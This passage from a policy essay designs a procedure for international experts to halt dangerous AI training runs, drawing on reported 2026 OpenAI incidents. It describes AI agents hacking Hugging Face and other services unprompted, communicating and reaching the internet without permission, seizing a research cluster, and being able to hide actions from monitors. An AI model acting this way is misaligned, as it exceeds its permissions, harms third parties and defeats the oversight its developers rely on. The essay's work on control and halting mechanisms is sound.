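| 1. Evidence | The monitoring system copies serious alerts to the technical body | None; the copy is immediate | The experts may never learn of the danger |
| 2. Recommendation | Three of the five experts | 6 hours from the alert | No halt |
| 3. Interim effect | Nobody | None; the halt binds when the experts issue it | The halt binds |
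| 4. Objection | Seven of the ten governments can reject the halt | 24 hours | The halt stands |
| 5. Execution | Data-centre staff stop the run | 1 hour from the recommendation | The chips' permission to run expires within a day |
| 6. Review | The experts can lift the halt at any time, or renew it once, subject to another 24-hour objection window. Any later renewal needs six governments in favour | 14 days for each period | The halt ends |

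### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, halted parts of its own work twice in 2026, and the dates suggest how fast such a procedure would have to be. In July it was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services.

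Most of the July dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the same dates for the two public announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| Sunday 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, then resumes the tests |
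| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, starting on a Saturday |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| Sunday 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra, an upcoming model, may have critical hacking ability |
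| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces another pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

Reports differ on when the September pause began. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on Friday 25 September to pause. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as counting 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which puts the start at Sunday 20 September. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI stopped some work first and the rest later.

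A company made all these decisions, not a group of states. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's managers could give an order to their own staff, whereas ten governments would have to find the responsible ministers, some of them on a Sunday, and then agree on what the evidence meant. OpenAI's timetable is therefore closer to the best case for states than to the likely one.

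### Evidence and the decision to recommend a halt

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack, but the managers who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A technical body that relied on reports from those managers would have known no more than they did.

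In the illustration, serious alerts therefore go straight to the experts. Governments would have to accept that foreign experts could see details of their most sensitive technology, and they would have to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

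Even a direct feed can miss things. In July, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests in which the agents misbehaved. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The experts would therefore need to be able to inspect the project themselves and follow a run from the start, as the Commission's observer follows the Single Resolution Board's work on a bank such as Banco Popular.

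Once they have evidence, the experts need a standard of proof. OpenAI used a low one for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed tighter controls by more than three weeks. But a low standard also produces more false alarms, so the experts will issue some halts that they later regret.

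OpenAI has since applied a reversed default to its own staff. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says that people still make the decision and that fully automatic shutdown is a later goal. Fortune adds that Anthropic, a rival developer, says it has built a similar tool. A joint project could apply the same rule during the six hours its experts have to decide, so that the run is paused while they read the logs.

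The procedure would not work if a government could block appointments until the experts' seats were empty, as the US did at the WTO. In the illustration, experts therefore stay until their successors arrive.

### Binding at once or after the window

If a halt does not bind until the objection window closes, whether it could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face depends on the length of the window and when the technical body acted. The table assumes that the governments would not have rejected the halt.

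| Imagined date of the recommendation | 12-hour window | 24-hour window | Ten-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May, after a team saw the forbidden internet use | In time | In time | In time, on 10 June |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | In time | In time | Too late, on 15 July |
| 10 July, when today's monitoring would have raised an alarm | Probably in time | Uncertain | Too late, on 20 July |
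| 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | Too late | Too late | Too late, on 30 July |

The 10 July date comes from OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted staff "more than a day" before the breach. If the experts took six hours to decide and governments then had 24 hours to object, the halt would take effect 30 hours after the alarm, which might have been too late. If governments had only 12 hours to object, it would take effect after 18 hours.

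The first two rows make the procedure look better than it is, because they assume that the experts would have recognised signs that OpenAI did not. Even so, the ten days that EU ministers have to reject a budget fine would have been enough only if the experts had acted on evidence from before July.

On 20 July, a week after the attack, even a short objection period would have come too late to prevent it. But the agents had continued, turning to OpenAI's own networks from 13 to 19 July and gaining full control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. If it had needed to wait ten days for governments to object, the tests could have continued until 29 July.

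The September pause shows another problem with a long window. If a technical body had recommended a halt on 20 September and it had taken effect ten days later, training would have stopped on 30 September. OpenAI had finished its repairs and resumed training by 1 October. The halt would have covered only one of the 11 days between 20 September and 1 October, and the model would have trained without the new safeguards for the other ten.

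In the illustration, the halt therefore binds as soon as the experts issue it, and states then vote only on whether to restart the run. The drawback is that a false alarm stops a harmless run.

A project could reduce that drawback with a narrower interim measure. It might cut the model off from the internet for 24 hours while training continues offline, and impose a full halt only if the states don't object. OpenAI did something similar after the July attack. It stopped work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. But a partial measure wouldn't help if the danger came from the training itself.

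### What a false alarm costs

Whether immediate halts are worth it depends on how often the experts are right. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and H the harm that the halt avoids, compared with waiting for an ordinary vote. Let C be the cost of stopping a safe run until the states reject the halt. The reversed default pays if

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (H + C).

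The numbers in this example are invented. Stopping the run costs $10 million a day in idle chips and lost time. If the danger is real, an immediate halt avoids $400 million of harm. The experts are right 5% of the time when they recommend a halt, so the expected benefit of halting is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. If states reject false alarms within 24 hours, the expected cost is 95% of $10 million, or $9.5 million, and the halt is worth it. If rejection takes ten days, the expected cost rises to $95 million, which is more than the expected benefit.

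| How long a false alarm stops the run | Cost of the stop | Probability of real danger needed | Worth it at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $5 million | 1.2% | Yes |
| 24 hours | $10 million | 2.4% | Yes |
| Ten days | $100 million | 20% | No |
| 14 days | $140 million | 26% | No |
| 28 days | $280 million | 41% | No |

A short window looks best here, but only if seven governments can vote within 24 hours. If they can't, a false alarm stands until the review on day 14, unless the experts withdraw it first, and the probability needed rises from 2.4% to 26%. Governments could lower the risk of missing the deadline by giving their ambassadors to the project standing authority to vote without asking their capitals.

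The result also depends heavily on H. If a dangerous run could cause $100 billion of harm, a 28-day halt would be worthwhile at a probability of just 0.28%. Somebody who thinks AI could cause human extinction will set H higher still and favour almost any halt, while a government that considers such fears exaggerated will reach the opposite result from the same formula. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it does show how members can differ over whether a rule is reckless.

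H must also exclude harm that an ordinary vote would have prevented. If the ten governments would have agreed to stop the run the same afternoon, reversing the default adds almost no benefit.

At a 5% success rate, 19 halts out of 20 would be false alarms. Even if the halts were worth the money, governments might lose patience well before the twentieth. The experts would need to explain each false alarm, and would probably need to raise their standard of proof if too many came in a row.

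### Stopping the machines

The experts' order has to reach somebody who can carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. A power switch in a data centre is one part of this, but the staff also need a legal duty to use it and a way to check that an order is genuine.

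An orderly stop is fairly simple inside the data centre. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so staff can end the run and later resume from the last copy with little lost work. Deciding what to stop is harder. A halt that covered only training and deployment would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were being tested and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI quarantined that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that nobody could run it elsewhere.

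The halt should therefore name a model and cover every use of it, including tests and internal work. This would also hinder safety research, because researchers need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety research to its more secure systems first. A joint project could allow the same exception if the technical body approved each experiment.

#### The host country's law

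Staff will normally obey the law of the country where they work. In the US, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

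The bill may not cover a training run. Tom's Hardware describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, whereas Lieu's office refers to systems that "can cause" it. The difference matters because a halt is supposed to come before the harm. The bill also gives the decision to an American official. If a joint project used data centres in the US, its other nine members would want a law requiring operators to stop when the technical body notifies them, without a separate decision in Washington.

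#### Permissions that expire

Chips that lock when their permission to run expires could enforce a halt even if the operator refused. Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose such chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Under their proposal, states would sign each set of rules for a limited period, for example three months, or one month while the technology is new.

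Those periods are too long for an emergency, so the illustration uses one-day permissions, which the technical body renews automatically unless a halt is in force. A fault or cyberattack at the technical body could prevent renewal and stop every run in the project within a day.

Aarne and Petrie propose handling missed renewals by letting a majority of the approving states extend the current rules, so that no single state can extract concessions by threatening to block renewal. In a project with ten members, however, six governments would be a majority and could use the extension to keep a run going, even though rejecting the halt takes seven. To prevent this, the extension would also need at least seven signatures.

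Another of their options, requiring each chip to have an operating licence from any one of several major states, would be worse for a halt. It protects users from a hostile government, because a chip stops working only if all those states refuse to license it. But it would also let the host state keep a run going alone.

A few states could also cheat by agreeing to a halt in public while secretly signing an extension for some of their data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering the signatures so that nobody could produce two conflicting ones, though they leave the details to further research. An operator could still avoid the halt by moving the run to chips made without the mechanism. The technology is still a proposal, so a project that started soon would have to rely on staff, inspectors and ordinary switches.

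### Renewing or lifting the halt

In the illustration, a halt ends after 14 days unless the experts renew it. A fixed end date makes the halt easier for governments to accept, but the date does not depend on whether the run has become safe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Lennart Finke grades several conditions for relaxing limits on AI under an agreement lasting years. The last column applies his grades to a single halted run.

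| Condition | How well it tracks the real risk | How easily states can verify it | Equivalent for a halted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | The halt ends after 14 days |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Smaller tests produce no new alerts |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Experts confirm that the repairs work |

People with a stake in the result can exploit any of these conditions. Finke points out that developers can prepare for a known end date, and that someone who wants the limits to stay could deliberately cause incidents. A member that feared falling behind might likewise cause incidents to keep a run halted.

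Finke leaves open the conditions for relaxing an agreement. He recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. The member states would have to accept the proposal, to guard against conditions that are too strict or too lax. If they could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A two-week halt needs a much quicker version. The experts could publish their restart conditions within three days, and these would stand unless the governments changed them by ordinary vote. The operator would then know what to repair, and the governments could object to an impossible demand before the review.

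OpenAI's restarts show why someone other than the operator should check the repairs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large run on 28 August after adopting new safety and security requirements. Judging by its count of the pause, it had stopped work again by 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access. The sources don't connect that model to the restarted run, but the new requirements had not prevented another escape.

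Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, then fixed the flaws they found. This is better evidence than a promise to be careful. But METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and although OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, they had not verified this. In the illustration, the experts would run such tests themselves before lifting a halt early.

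If they are still worried after 14 days, they can renew the halt once by the same reversed vote. After 28 days, the halt ends unless six governments vote to renew it again. A dangerous run could then resume even if five governments favoured the halt, with three against and two undecided. To limit the damage, the project could restart in stages, with small runs first, as OpenAI did in August.

### Objections and replies

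#### The experts may hold back

The experts may be as reluctant to recommend a halt as the European Commission was to recommend fines, including those it cancelled in 2016. Companies are also reluctant to apply their own rules. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might already have reached a point at which company policy required a pause.

An expert who hesitates to end a run may be willing to stop it for 14 days, particularly if colleagues can lift the halt the next day. The treaty could also require the experts to publish their reasons whenever a serious alert does not lead to a halt, so that not halting a run would carry some risk for them too. This would not remove the pressure on them, and experts whom governments can reappoint would still have their careers to think about.

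#### States may refuse to join

A powerful state has little reason to accept a rule that lets four other states stop its most important research. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block new restrictions, as the US would have under Forethought's plan.

States might accept more if each halt were short and they could leave the project. But if a state could leave immediately, it could escape a halt by withdrawing. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about that long. That notice period would outlast a 28-day halt, so a state could still leave if it thought the experts were abusing their power, but not in time to spare a particular run from a halt.

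#### The host state may ignore the halt

A treaty that binds the host state could still fail, because the host's police and courts control what happens in the data centre. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the US was ahead of China and so was not going to be "putting on brakes". He was speaking about national policy, not a joint project, but a host government with that view might well order staff to continue.

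Fines would not stop a government, and might not stop a company. If each day of a halt cost the company $10 million, an invented figure, a $20 million daily fine would make obeying cheaper. But if the company expected the run to earn $30 million a day, it would make more money by continuing and paying the fine. Physical control is more reliable. The members could spread the computing across several countries, so that no single host had enough chips to finish the run, or use permissions that expire. Both options would slow ordinary work, and a host that built the chips might find a way around the permissions.

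#### Rivals outside the project may gain

OpenAI paused in August, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules. States would also worry about different release schedules, and a halt would not reduce the danger from a rival's model.

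A single halt need not use up much of a country's lead. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the US led the project, a 14-day halt would use up roughly 7% of that lead and a 28-day halt about 13%. The share would be much larger if halts were repeated or the lead were only a few weeks.

Bringing the rival into the project would address the problem more directly. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that each decide whether to keep to an AI agreement or break it and race. They estimate that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement if winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and the first bloc to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. The model is simple, as they acknowledge, and it assumes that both governments believe in the risk.

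#### A small minority may prolong a halt

The four governments that protect a halt from rejection may not be the ones that bear the losses from it. They might use their votes to delay a model that would mainly benefit the host, or to bargain for a larger share of the profits. In the illustration they can do this for at most 28 days, after which the halt needs six supporters. They also can't start a halt, because only the experts can recommend one.

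The experts could avoid the limit by letting a halt expire on day 28 and issuing another on day 29 for the same reasons. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require new evidence for another halt on the same run. It would also have to specify who decides whether the evidence is new, and what happens to the run while they decide.
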